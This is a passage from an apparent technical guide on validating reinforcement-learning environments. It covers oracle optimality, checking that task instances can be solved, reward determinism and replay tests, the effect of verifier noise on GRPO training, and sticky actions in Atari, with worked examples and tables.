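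Once the goal is on the map and within reach, this difference does little harm, because the 100 for the goal exceeds any exploration bonus available in nine moves. Before then, it can change which route the oracle chooses. Suppose four moves remain. The corridor ahead has four new cells and a 10% chance of containing the goal, while going back over two known cells leads to two new ones with a 30% chance. The exploration rewards are 4 for the corridor and 1.8 for going back. Unless the map also includes probabilities for the goal's position, the oracle takes the corridor, and its chance of success is 20 percentage points lower. Lin and colleagues call only the Mastermind oracle optimal. The maze oracle is better described as a strong planner that an agent could beat.

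### Converse optimality

A robot arm's joints can be at any angle, so no table can list all its states. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) choose the value function and policy first, then construct an environment for which both are optimal, so they don't need to search for an optimum. This approach, called converse optimality, usually uses costs, so lower values are better.

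The proof uses the Bellman residual:

R_V(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s).

Here c is the cost of one action, γ is the discount, and V(s) is the claimed minimum of all future discounted costs from s. The value function V and policy π are optimal if

- R_V(s, π(s)) = 0 for every state s
- R_V(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a.

The equality means that V is the exact cost of following π. The inequality means that V(s) is never more than the cost of any action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Applying the inequality at each later state shows that V(s) is at most the total cost of any other policy, provided the remaining discounted value shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. For environments with unbounded costs, that condition needs a separate argument, as Ouerdane and colleagues acknowledge.

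A one-dimensional example shows how this works. A cart at position s moves to s + a, each step costs 1.5s² + a², and γ is 0.5. Take V(s) = 2s² and π(s) = −s/2. The residual is

1.5s² + a² + 0.5 × 2(s + a)² − 2s² = 2(a + s/2)².

This is zero when a = −s/2 and positive for every other action, so both conditions hold at every position. Checking them did not require searching for the best policy.

To design the cart this way, the author would start with V and the costs, then ask where the cart must go when the agent does nothing. Call that position f(s). In this example the Bellman equation reduces to f(s)² = s², so f(s) = s works, and so does f(s) = −s with the opposite action. With more dimensions, the requirement is

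sᵀ(P − Q)s = f(s)ᵀ H(s) f(s),

where P and Q are the matrices that define V and the cost of being in a state, and H(s) depends on P, the discount, the cost of actions and how actions affect the motion. The equation fixes the size of f(s), measured by H, but not its direction. The author can therefore rotate the motion in complicated ways without changing V. Random noise with a mean of zero and constant variance adds a constant to V and leaves the best action unchanged.

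Ibrahim and colleagues run three checks before releasing an environment:

1. They test that a matrix in the Bellman equation is positive definite across a chosen region. This makes the residual bowl-shaped in the action, so there is a single best action.
2. They calculate the residual for the oracle's action at a grid of states and require it to be below a small tolerance.
3. They simulate the oracle and reject the environment if its path diverges.

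The first two checks together cover both conditions for optimality at the tested states. At other states, the proof relies on the algebra, and the numerical tests mainly catch coding errors.

Ibrahim and colleagues then trained five standard algorithms on a simulated planar arm and on a vehicle whose controls act with a delay. Ouerdane and colleagues also report results for a quadrotor-like task. The table gives each algorithm's average excess cost as a multiple of the minimum cost, so 1 means twice the minimum.

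| Environment | Closest to the optimum | Furthest from the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, varied starting positions | TD3: 58.5 | A2C: 2,360 |
| Arm, fixed starting position | PPO: 64.6 | TD3: 1,530 |
| Vehicle with delayed controls | PPO: 15.8 | DDPG: 14,600 |
| Quadrotor-like task | PPO: 0.59 | DDPG: 2.18 |

PPO would rank first on the vehicle if the algorithms were compared only with each other, but its excess cost was still nearly 16 times the known minimum (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 30.7). PPO and A2C also had far more training interaction on the vehicle than the other algorithms, which makes the ranking unfair but doesn't affect the measured gap between PPO and the optimum.

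The certificate applies only to the environment and reward that it describes. In Ouerdane and colleagues' own study of 160 generated systems, the formulas make V optimal for a penalty of 4.8‖s‖² + ‖a‖² at each moment, but the agents trained on ‖s‖² + ‖a‖². The study's main result, that changing the optimiser changed the spread of outcomes, doesn't depend on V being right, because every run started from the same state and had its score divided by the same number. But the individual scores don't measure how close an agent came to the best result for the reward it trained on.

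Another experiment used five environments, four of which have a value function with a sharp crease. One of those four fails the test for optimality because the required quantity is 1.428, below the threshold of 1.9. Ouerdane and colleagues say they exclude it from the certified results, but the caption of their summary table includes it. An average over certified environments should include only those that passed the test.

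Converse optimality can't certify an existing website or game, because the author must be able to choose the environment's dynamics. The Bellman residual is more widely useful because anyone who can write down a candidate V for an existing environment can check the two conditions without solving for the optimum.

### What the methods cost, and what to report without a proof

| Method | What the author needs | How the work grows |
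|---|---|---|
| Adding up payments | The reward code | With the number of payment rules, however many states there are |
| Backward induction | Every state, action and outcome | With states × actions × time steps, and each new yes-or-no fact doubles the states |
| Belief planning | The probabilities of hidden facts and observations as well | With the number of distinct beliefs, which can multiply at every step |
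| Converse optimality | Freedom to design the environment | Slowly for the formulas, but exponentially for a full grid of test states |

Backward induction on the 8-by-8 grid covers 256 states at 30 time steps, or 7,680 values, which a computer can calculate in a moment. With ten keys and ten doors, the grid has about 2 billion values. Three guesses of Mastermind allow about 110 million sequences of guesses and replies, and each extra guess multiplies that by 960, although many sequences lead to the same belief about the code. A nine-joint arm has 18 state dimensions, so a test grid with ten points along each would need 10¹⁸ states, and the environment's author can test only a sample of them.

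For larger environments the author often has only bounds. If an oracle uses the agent's observations and actions, its average return is a lower bound on the maximum, apart from sampling error. An upper bound can come from adding up the payments or from solving an easier version of the task, such as one without walls or with the hidden state visible. Every policy for the real task also works in the easier version, so the easier maximum can't be lower. (For some business tasks, an optimisation solver can supply the bound.)

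Suppose the oracle averages 0.92 and the upper bound is 1.0. An agent that averages 0.85 then has an optimality gap between 0.07 and 0.15. The developer should report that range, because reporting 0.07 alone would assume without proof that the oracle is optimal.

If an oracle reads hidden state and is optimal among policies with that information, its score is an upper bound for the agent. If it isn't optimal, its score is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because the agent may be unable to match it or may exceed it. The developer should then report the score as a reference result and look for an upper bound another way.

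The report should state the reward, the time limit and the information the oracle used, along with the assumptions behind any upper bound, such as that each reward is given only once. The oracle's score is only the "best known" score until the lower and upper bounds meet.

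## Checking that every task instance can be solved

A successful oracle run shows that one instance can be solved, but training may use thousands. To find the ones that can't be solved, the developer runs the oracle on many instances and works out the cause of each failure.

### Running the oracle and sorting its failures

1. List the instances. If training will use a fixed set, list all of it. If a generator makes new instances from random seeds, draw a sample of seeds at the difficulty settings that training will use.
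2. Load the configuration file that training will use, so that the oracle gets the agent's time limit, action format and permissions.
3. Run the oracle on each instance until the environment reports termination or truncation.
4. For each failure, log the seed, the version of the code, the return, the number of actions, how the episode ended and which subgoal the oracle was working on.
5. Run each failed seed again, first with the same limit and then with one about ten times longer.

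If the two runs with the same limit give different results in an environment that should be deterministic, that is a separate fault, and the developer should fix it first.

In a solvability check, a success after time has run out counts as a failure, but the truncation flag that signals the time limit is easy to overlook. The sample code in Farama Foundation's *Expert Trajectories* for running Meta-World's scripted policies discards the flag and loops until the environment reports success. That works for collecting demonstrations, but a solvability check needs the flag.

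Suppose 1,000 seeds of the key-and-door grid produce three failures:

| Seed | Return | Where the oracle stopped | With 300 actions allowed | Shortest solution | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 0 | No route to the key | Fails again | None | Impossible instance |
| 407 | 0.3 | Four moves from the goal | Succeeds in 34 actions | 34 actions | Time limit too tight |
| 655 | 0.1 | No route to the door | Fails again | 15 actions | Faulty oracle |

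A breadth-first search over all 256 states of the grid finds the shortest solutions. For seed 112, the search runs out of new states without reaching the goal. This proves that no policy can solve the instance, which a failed oracle run can't prove. For seed 655, the search finds a route that the oracle missed because its map still marked the key's cell as an obstacle after the agent had picked up the key. That cell was the only way to the door.

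Each cause needs a different repair. If an instance is impossible, the developer should change the generator, for example by placing the key only in cells the agent can reach while the door is closed. Deleting seed 112 is enough for a fixed list of tasks, but a generator will keep producing similar instances.

The developer can confirm that the original limit was too tight by checking that even the shortest solution exceeds it. Success under the longer limit isn't enough to prove this, because the oracle may have taken a detour. If the original limit was too tight, the developer can raise it or reject starting positions too far from the goal. A new limit of exactly 34 would leave a learning agent no room for a wrong turn.

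To show that the oracle is at fault, the developer needs a solution within the limit from another source, such as a search, a second program or a person. After repairing the oracle, the developer should rerun it on all 1,000 seeds, since the change could break cases that used to pass.

In a large environment the search may never finish, and no other solver may succeed. The log should then say "unknown".

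### BabyAI's impossible levels

Each BabyAI level is a generator that makes a new layout from each seed. Malek and colleagues left three levels out of their benchmark because those levels can generate impossible tasks. In one of them, Unlock, seed 63 produces a task where the agent is told to open a green door, but the only green key is in the room behind that door. Every policy fails this task, including one that can see the whole map.

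Their solver, OmniBot, completed every instance of the other 16 levels, with 500 seeds per level in each of three tasks. If the pool had included seed 63 of Unlock, no solver could have scored 100%. The score is good evidence that OmniBot works on those 16 levels, but it doesn't measure how often the three excluded levels produce an impossible task.

The researchers removed the levels for a reason that didn't depend on OmniBot's results. If they had deleted every instance that OmniBot failed, it would have scored 100% automatically, and a bug in OmniBot could have made them delete good tasks.

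Removing whole levels narrows the benchmark. Of the 16 that remain, only BossLevel requires the agent to unlock a door that the instruction doesn't mention. Correcting the generators, or rejecting individual seeds after a proof like the one for seed 63, would have kept more of these tasks.

### Meta-World's time limit

The main problem in Meta-World was the time limit. Increasing it from 150 to 200 steps raised the scripted policy's success rate on Disassemble from 50% to 91%, and *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* trained its agents with the longer limit.

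At 150 steps, an agent that matched the script would have completed Disassemble half the time. A developer who hadn't run the script might have spent weeks trying to improve the learning algorithm.

The next step in explaining the nine remaining failures in 100 would be to rerun those starting positions with, say, 500 steps. Any that succeeded would suggest that the limit is still too short or the controller is slow, and someone would have to check the rest for objects out of the arm's reach. A success rate above 90% is a reasonable test of the script, but several in every hundred starting positions could still be impossible.

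### Goals that may be out of reach

*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the cause of a failure is often hard to establish. The state is a row of 32 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At each step the agent flips one cell, then a fixed rule updates every cell at once from its own value and those of its two neighbours. The default goal is to reach a row of zeros within 32 steps.

Rules of this kind are numbered from 0 to 255, and some of them make the goal impossible to reach. Rule 255 sets every cell to 1 whatever the row looked like before, so no sequence of flips can produce a row of zeros. Under other rules, the goal can be reached only from some starting rows.

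Pan's oracle is a planner that knows the rule. At each step it simulates 512 random sequences of eight flips and makes the first flip of the best one. It succeeds in 18.7% of episodes. Each search covers roughly one in two billion of the 32⁸ (about 1.1 trillion) possible sequences.

Every success proves that the instance can be solved. The other 81.3% of episodes include both unreachable goals and solvable instances where the planner missed the solution, so a failure doesn't show whether an instance can be solved. Pan therefore presents the 18.7% success rate as a reference for this planning budget, not as an upper bound.

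In a smaller version with 16 cells and 16 steps, such a planner missed many solutions. Pan reports that every rule was feasible at this size, though the sweep presumably left out rule 255. The planner succeeded in only 10% of episodes under rule 30 and 5% under rule 110, while agents trained on one rule at a time, using a method that infers the rule from recent steps, reached 95% and 94%. Most of the episodes the planner failed under those two rules must therefore have been solvable.

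Failed training runs are also poor evidence that a task is impossible. In the 32-cell version, two kinds of agent trained only on rule 204 never succeeded. But rule 204 leaves every cell unchanged, so a program that flips each 1 to 0 in turn always solves the task within 32 steps.

To prove that a goal is unreachable, the developer needs either an argument like the one for rule 255 or a complete search. A program can do the search by working backwards from the goal, collecting the rows that can reach it in one step, then in two, up to the limit. There are 65,536 possible rows with 16 cells and about 4.3 billion with 32. At one bit each, the 4.3 billion rows fit in half a gigabyte of memory, but they take far longer to search.

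*The Winnability of Klondike Solitaire and Many Other Patience Games* (2019) reports "unwinnable" and "unknown" separately on a much larger scale. For Spanish Patience, a solver sorted 10 million random deals into 9,986,239 winnable, 13,746 unwinnable and 15 unknown. The unwinnable share of that sample is therefore between 0.1375% and 0.1376%, so counting the unknown deals as unwinnable would hardly change the result. In TAPE, doing the same could falsely label most of the benchmark's episodes as impossible.

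### How many instances to run

If a fraction p of a generator's levels are impossible, the chance that an oracle succeeds in all of n independent runs is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance is exactly (1 − p)ⁿ if the oracle solves every solvable level.

| Impossible levels | Chance that 100 runs all succeed | Chance that 300 runs all succeed | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
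| 5% | 0.6% | Less than 0.001% | 59 |
| 2% | 13% | 0.2% | 149 |
| 1% | 37% | 4.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 2,995 |

If 2% of levels are impossible, a developer who tests 100 random levels has a 13% chance of missing the problem. Testing 300 reduces that chance to about 0.2%.

The same formula bounds the failure rate p when all n runs succeed. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After 300 runs without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the oracle's failure rate on this generator is below about 1%. The same bound applies to the share of impossible instances, because the oracle fails on all of them.

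The bound applies only to the distribution the seeds came from. If training starts with small mazes and moves on to large ones, 300 small mazes provide no bound for the large ones. The bound also applies to the pool as a whole, so individual levels can be less reliable than it suggests. Three hundred runs spread evenly over 16 levels give about 19 runs per level, and any one level could still have a failure rate of around 15%. A level or feature that is more likely to fail than the others, such as locked doors, needs its own sample.

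A solvability check on a small sample of seeds can easily miss a fault. Malek and colleagues evaluated language models on 20 seeds per level, the prime numbers from 2 to 71. A check on the same seeds would have missed the impossible Unlock instance that they illustrate, which uses seed 63.

When some runs fail, a different calculation is needed. With one failure in 300 runs, the usual symmetric interval for the failure rate is −0.3% to 1.0%, which includes impossible negative rates. Malek and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for rates near 0% or 100%, which here is 0.06% to 1.9%. For Disassemble, with 91 successes in 100 runs, the Wilson interval for the success rate is 84% to 95%.

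How small the bound needs to be depends on how the developer will use the instances. A training run can usually tolerate one impossible level in a thousand, but in a fixed test set of 100 tasks, one impossible task lowers the maximum score by a percentage point.

### Checking everything, or generating only solvable instances

If the oracle can run on every instance in a fixed set, there is no need to estimate from a sample how many can be solved. If each WorkArena script took 30 seconds, checking all 19,912 instances would take about 166 hours on one machine, or a little over eight hours on 20. That is feasible before a release but too slow after every edit, when checking a sample is more practical.

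A generator that makes new levels throughout training has no complete list to check. The developer can instead run the oracle on each level as it appears and discard any it can't solve. Every remaining level is solvable, but a weak oracle will also discard hard levels that a good agent could have learned from. The developer should count the discarded levels and sort a sample of them by the three causes.

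Another option is to build the guarantee into the generator. *Active Learning for Classifying 2D Grid-Based Level Completability* (2023) describes constraint-based generators that produce a reference solution along with each level. *Analysis of Robustness of a Large Game Corpus* (2025) used one called Sturgeon, which can generate an entire playthrough with the level. The guarantee holds only if the generator's model of the rules matches the real environment, so it is worth replaying some of the playthroughs there, with the real time limit.

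Sturgeon can also generate levels whose goal is provably unreachable from the start. The researchers made unsolvable crate-pushing puzzles by moving a crate into a corner or changing the number of crates. A few levels like these make good controls, because if the oracle completes one, the environment may be letting agents walk through walls.

Generators that learn from examples can't offer the same guarantee. *Guided Game Level Repair via Explainable AI* (2024) calls unsolvable levels almost inevitable with current machine-learning models and describes several ways to repair them. One uses a pathfinding agent that repairs a level while testing it, which makes more levels solvable but takes longer.

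A generator can also pair a valid level with a valid task that can't be completed in it. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) studies gridworlds where both the task and the level are random, so a task may call for a blue ball in a level that has none. One of its samplers places the objects that the task mentions, but this alone wouldn't prevent a ball from being behind a locked door with no key. The paper also describes an approach in which one agent acts first and the state it reaches becomes a second agent's goal, so the first agent's run proves that the goal can be reached.

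*Beyond Fixed Tasks* uses a curriculum that tries to select problems that are solvable but challenging for the current agent, rather than removing every unsolvable problem before training. This can avoid much wasted training, but if the agent scores zero on both an impossible level and a very hard one, the curriculum has little information to distinguish them. An oracle can distinguish them if it solves the hard one.

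Some generators come with no guarantee that every instance can be solved. For Procgen, a set of procedurally generated games, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states only that the designers believe more than 99% of levels in each environment can be solved. About 300 oracle runs per environment without a failure would support that belief at 95% confidence.

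### Environments with random outcomes

In Frozen Lake, a small gridworld in Gymnasium, the player has to cross the ice without falling into a hole. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. According to Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time by default and otherwise slips to either side. Random maps always contain a path to the goal, but even a player who knows the path may slip into a hole.

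In such an environment, one success proves only that the goal can be reached with some luck. The developer needs to know the highest success rate any policy can achieve, which backward induction can calculate for a map this small.

OpenAI's Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, once set its reward thresholds above that maximum. A reward threshold is the average return at which a task counts as solved, and Gym set it at 0.78 for the 4-by-4 map and 0.99 for the 8-by-8 map. ZhiqingXiao (2021), in *FrozenLake*, calculated that the best possible averages were about 0.74 on the 4-by-4 map with its 100-step limit and 0.91 on the 8-by-8 map with its 200-step limit. The maintainers accepted a correction that lowered both thresholds.

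The time limit accounts for part of the shortfall. Without a limit, the best success rate on the small map is about 0.82, according to *FrozenLake v1 DP demo*. The demo's optimal policy averaged 0.77 over 100 episodes, with a standard error of about 0.04, so the test can't distinguish a true rate of 0.74 from one of 0.82.

A pass threshold should be far enough below the calculated maximum to allow for chance. If the maximum success rate is p* and the oracle runs for n episodes, the standard error is √(p*(1 − p*)/n). For the small map with 1,000 episodes, this is about 0.014. A threshold of 0.70 would reject an optimal oracle about 0.2% of the time and pass an oracle with a true success rate of 0.65 about 0.05% of the time. With only 100 episodes, the same threshold would reject the optimal oracle about 15% of the time and pass the weaker one about 17% of the time.

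If the maximum is too hard to calculate, the developer can first switch off the randomness, where the environment allows it, to confirm that a route exists within the time limit, and then run the oracle several times on each instance with the randomness on. An oracle with a 74% chance of success fails five times in a row with probability 0.26⁵, or about 0.1%. Among 1,000 solvable instances, roughly one would fail all five runs, so an instance that fails all five needs more runs before anyone labels it impossible.

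The log should keep a separate success rate for each instance. If 99 instances have a rate of 0.75 and one is impossible, the overall average is still 0.74.

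## Checking that the same behaviour always earns the same reward

When an oracle fails on an instance it solved before, the environment may be random by design, or the reward may vary when it shouldn't. To tell which, the developer has to repeat the same actions with the same seed and compare the rewards. Running the oracle again isn't enough, because it may act differently the second time.

### Three meanings of "deterministic"

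Developers use the word for three properties:

- The reward function is deterministic if going from state s to state s′ by action a always earns the same reward.
- The transitions are deterministic if taking action a in state s always leads to the same next state.
- The environment is reproducible if the seed fixes every random outcome, so that the same starting state, actions and seed always give the same states and rewards.

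Frozen Lake has a deterministic reward function, which gives 1 for reaching the goal, but its transitions are random because the player may slip. The environment is reproducible as long as every slip comes from the seeded random generator.

Random transitions can make a deterministic reward look random. In *STORI*, a benchmark that adds randomness to Atari games, Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) describe a version of Breakout in which the ball has a 15% chance of bouncing off a block without destroying it or earning points. The reward function is still deterministic, because the points always match what happened to the block. If breaking a block only sometimes earned points, the reward function itself would be random.

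An environment with a faulty reward can still pass a replay test, because replaying a recording only tests reproducibility. Suppose the goal reward in the key-and-door grid fails to register 5% of the time, and the seeded random number generator determines when. Replaying a recording with its original seed then gives the same result every time. Running the oracle on many seeds would expose the fault, because about one run in 20 would end with a total reward of 0.3.

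### What equal returns leave open

If the oracle scores 1.0 on 1,000 seeds of the grid, it is tempting to conclude that everything is deterministic. The scores don't establish any of the three properties away from the oracle's path:

- The oracle never walks into a wall. If the code subtracts a random penalty for doing so, no oracle run will reveal it, but a learning agent will hit walls constantly.
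- Every Frozen Lake episode that reaches the goal returns 1, however many times the player slipped on the way.
- An environment that ignores the seed and draws a new layout each time can also give the oracle 1.0 every time.

Even on the oracle's path, two runs can have the same return but different rewards at individual steps, because the return is a sum. For example, if the reward for the key sometimes arrives one action late, the total is still 1.0.

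The developer should therefore also record runs by a policy that does nothing, a policy that acts at random, and an oracle that switches to random actions partway through. The switching oracle is useful because it gets through the locked door, which a random policy seldom does. The developer doesn't need to know the correct reward for these runs, since the test only checks whether two replays match.

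### The replay test

1. Run a policy once. Save the seed, the configuration and the version of the code, then the action, observation, reward and termination flags at every step.
2. Reset the environment with the same seed and submit the saved actions. Don't run the policy again, because it might notice a change and still reach the goal by another route.
3. Compare the two runs step by step and find the first difference. If the observations differ before the rewards do, start with the transitions. If only the rewards differ, start with the reward code.
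4. Repeat the replay under each condition in the table.

| Replay condition | Likely causes if this replay differs |
|---|---|
| New copy of the environment, same process | Randomness that the seed doesn't control, a flaky test or a language-model judge |
| Same copy, after a reset | Leftover state, such as an old file or a flag that the reset didn't clear |
| Fresh process | State that an earlier run left in memory, or an order that varies between processes, such as that of a Python set of strings |
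| Another machine | Different library versions, time zone or order of floating-point additions |
| Many copies running at once | Timeouts, shared files or databases, or a different order of additions |
| Clock set to another date | Code that reads the date or time |

The comparisons can isolate a cause only if the basic replay, with a new copy in the same process, is reliable. If that replay already differs 5% of the time, a single difference under load is weak evidence that the load caused it.

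As an example of leftover state, suppose the grid keeps a flag that stops the agent from collecting the key reward twice, and `reset` doesn't clear it. The first episode returns 1.0 and the second returns 0.9. The step-by-step comparison shows the difference at action 4, where the reward drops from 0.1 to 0.

Leftover state can also make a task too easy. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe how KernelBench, a benchmark for writing code for graphics processors, left correct answers in the processor's memory, where agents could read them. Zhu and colleagues recommend clearing old data before each task. They also recommend freezing the environment at release, because a replay may not match if the task depends on a live website.

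Adding the same floating-point numbers in a different order can change the total because a computer rounds after each addition. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 gives exactly 1.0, but 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 gives 0.9999999999999999. A verifier that requires a total of at least 1.0 would accept the first result and reject the second. Parallel programs may add numbers in a different order on each run. The developer should therefore allow a small tolerance when comparing continuous rewards and look for thresholds that turn a rounding difference into a failure.

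When a simulator runs many robots at once, the developer should replay the whole set of environments. A reply in *Individual envs are not deterministic?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, explains that repeating the same set from a fixed seed should give the same results, even though individual environments within the set can differ. A user in the thread reported that a bowl still flew out of a robot arm's gripper at different angles in different sessions, even with the positions and path fixed. The user suspected the physics engine.

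### Separating the verifier from the environment

If either the verifier or the environment could be causing the rewards to differ, the developer can save one final outcome and have the verifier score it repeatedly. If the scores vary, the fault is in the verifier. If the scores always agree but full replays still earn different rewards, the developer should look at the environment.

In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark developers to prevent flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. For a language-model judge, they ask for evidence of its accuracy, agreement with people and self-consistency. Marking the same output repeatedly measures only self-consistency, and a judge can give the same wrong mark every time.

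Timeouts are easy to mistake for wrong answers. A solution that takes 50 seconds on an idle machine may exceed a 60-second limit when 100 others are running. The log should record "timed out" separately from "incorrect". Zhu and colleagues similarly recommend detecting interruptions in outside services and stopping the evaluation.

### NetHack and the full moon

In May 2024, Bartłomiej Cupiał and Maciej Wołczyk had a neural network that consistently scored 5,000 points in NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, until its score suddenly dropped to 3,000. Ars Technica (2024) reported that they went back to earlier code, restored their entire software stack from a backup and rebuilt everything from scratch, but the score stayed at 3,000. Cupiał then asked Jens Tuyls, whose model of expert play they had used, and Tuyls said the cause was probably a full moon.

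NetHack reads the date from the computer's clock. During a full moon, the player gets extra luck and werecreatures mostly stay in animal form, so the game should be slightly easier. The network probably did worse because it had not trained under these conditions. According to NetHack Wiki's *Time*, the game checks the date only when someone starts or restores a game, and each of its eight moon phases lasts three or four days.

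A hundred replays on the same afternoon would have matched. Restoring the software didn't help because the restored copy read the same clock. If the researchers had replayed a recording from the previous week, they would have seen a difference at the start, where the game displays a message about the full moon. Setting the clock back would then have confirmed the cause.

The scoring rules hadn't changed, but the starting state included the date, which the seed didn't control. A developer can set a fixed date in the configuration file, or vary the date during training if the agent has to handle full moons.

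### What existing tests cover

Gymnasium's automatic checker includes a very short replay. It resets the environment twice with seed 123 and compares the random generator's states and, usually, the first observations. It then takes the same random action after two identical resets and compares the results. An ordinary numerical reward must match exactly, while arrays such as observations may differ by about 0.00001. The checker skips the action test if the author has marked the environment as nondeterministic.

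Checking a single step is a poor test of delayed rewards, although it should be enough for most environments according to a comment in the checker's code. The grid gives no reward before action 4, so the checker would compare 0 with 0 and pass the grid even if its goal reward were random.

OpenAI Gym had a longer test, which Qodo reproduces. It makes two copies of an environment, gives them the same seed and actions, and compares their observations and rewards at every step. The actions are random and may never reach the goal, but a developer could substitute the oracle's recorded actions. The test would still not detect observations or rewards that depend on the date, because both copies run in the same process at almost the same time.

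Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, define a test case as a pair,

x = (s₀, key),

where s₀ is a state of the simulator and the key determines all the randomness that follows. Saving the state as well as the key allows a test to start anywhere, such as one move from the goal or beside a wall that the oracle never touches. This makes it much cheaper to test rewards late in an episode. It works only if s₀ and the key include everything that affects the outcome, which for NetHack would include the date.

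### How many repeats are enough

If a reward is wrong 5% of the time, a developer who runs ten repeats has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing the fault. The developer needs 59 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the same number as for finding impossible levels that make up 5% of a generator's output.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent. Fifty-nine replays on the same afternoon test only one date, and 59 runs on an idle machine can't measure how often timeouts occur under load. The developer should spread the repeats across the conditions in the replay table and record how many errors occur in each.

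Repeats spread across different tasks can also miss a fault that affects only one of them. Suppose one task in a set of 100 has a test that fails 5% of the time. Fifty-nine repeats across the whole set will probably run that task once or not at all, so each task needs its own 59 repeats, or 5,900 in total. If the suspected fault is in the verifier, the developer can rescore saved outcomes instead of replaying every episode. At two seconds per score, this takes a little over three hours on one machine.

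### How an inconsistent reward affects training

Many methods for training language models compare several attempts at the same task. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), each attempt gets an advantage, a number that determines whether training makes that behaviour more or less likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, give the formula as

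Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε),

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

If eight attempts are all correct and the verifier works, every reward is 1 and every advantage is 0, so the group causes no update. If the verifier wrongly gives one attempt 0, the mean falls to 0.875 and the standard deviation is √(0.875 × 0.125) = 0.331. The advantages are then

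- (0 − 0.875) / 0.331 = −2.65 for the attempt with the false zero
- (1 − 0.875) / 0.331 = +0.38 for each of the others.

Training now pushes strongly against a correct attempt. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives −2.47 and +0.35.) With a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false zero among eight correct attempts is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, so about a third of the groups that should cause no update cause a misleading one.

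The error has less effect on a task that the agent gets right half the time. With four correct attempts and four wrong ones, wrongly scoring a correct attempt as zero changes its advantage from +1 to −0.77. Each inconsistent reward therefore does the most damage on tasks that the agent has nearly mastered.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found a similar pattern in a mathematical model of GRPO. They summarised the verifier's quality as

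J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate),

where a false positive rewards a wrong attempt and a false negative rejects a correct one. In the model, wrong answers die out if J is positive, show no systematic change if J is 0, and take over if J is negative. A 5% rate of false zeros gives J = 0.95, so the agent still learns.

However, false negatives slow learning towards the end. With perfect rewards, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of training steps. With any false negatives, it falls in proportion to 1/t. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth then takes about ten times as many steps, rather than about three times as many. Rad and colleagues' prediction that noise affects the speed of learning but not the final result assumes unlimited training time.

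Gupta and Joshi report mixed results from real training runs with reversed rewards. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after clean training, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed. In a study of programming tasks, reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing the rewards for whole groups of attempts at the same task, at rates up to 15%, lowered them by less than 2. The damage therefore depends on whether attempts at the same task receive the same error.

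In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model trained on school mathematics scored 51.7% with exact rewards and 51.6% with 10% of them reversed. With 30% reversed, its two runs scored 48.1% and 50.1%. Only one run at 10% was usable, which is too little evidence to rule out a small loss.

A random error rate of 5% is therefore unlikely to ruin a training run, but it can waste time and lower the score by a few points. Timeouts are more worrying because they aren't entirely random. They mostly reject slow solutions, so an agent can learn to avoid a slow method even when it is the only correct one.

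If the developer can't remove the errors, repeated oracle runs can at least estimate how often correct behaviour fails. Control policies can estimate how often wrong behaviour passes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses these two rates to correct the reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

Here ρ₀ is the false-positive rate and ρ₁ is the false-negative rate. With the study's rates of 0.1 and 0.2, an observed reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and an observed reward of 0 becomes −0.14, so correct attempts average 1 and wrong ones average 0. In experiments with Qwen and Llama models, this correction and a related one recovered most of the loss. Group normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any shift or scaling applied equally to every attempt, so the correction has to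 be applied where normalisation can't cancel it.

### Why Atari environments add randomness

One weakness of a fully deterministic environment is that an agent can succeed by memorising a list of actions. The Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, and the original Arcade Learning Environment, which researchers use to train agents on Atari games, always started a game in the same state.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) uses an algorithm called the Brute to demonstrate the problem. The Brute stores the action sequences it has tried, repeats the best one and occasionally changes it at random to look for a better one. One try is enough to learn what a sequence earns, because the same sequence always earns the same reward.

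As a remedy, the paper recommends "sticky actions". At each step, the environment ignores the agent's new action with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous one. The table gives average scores for the Brute and for DQN, a neural-network agent that reacts to the screen.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
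| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders until the actions became sticky. DQN's scores hardly changed.

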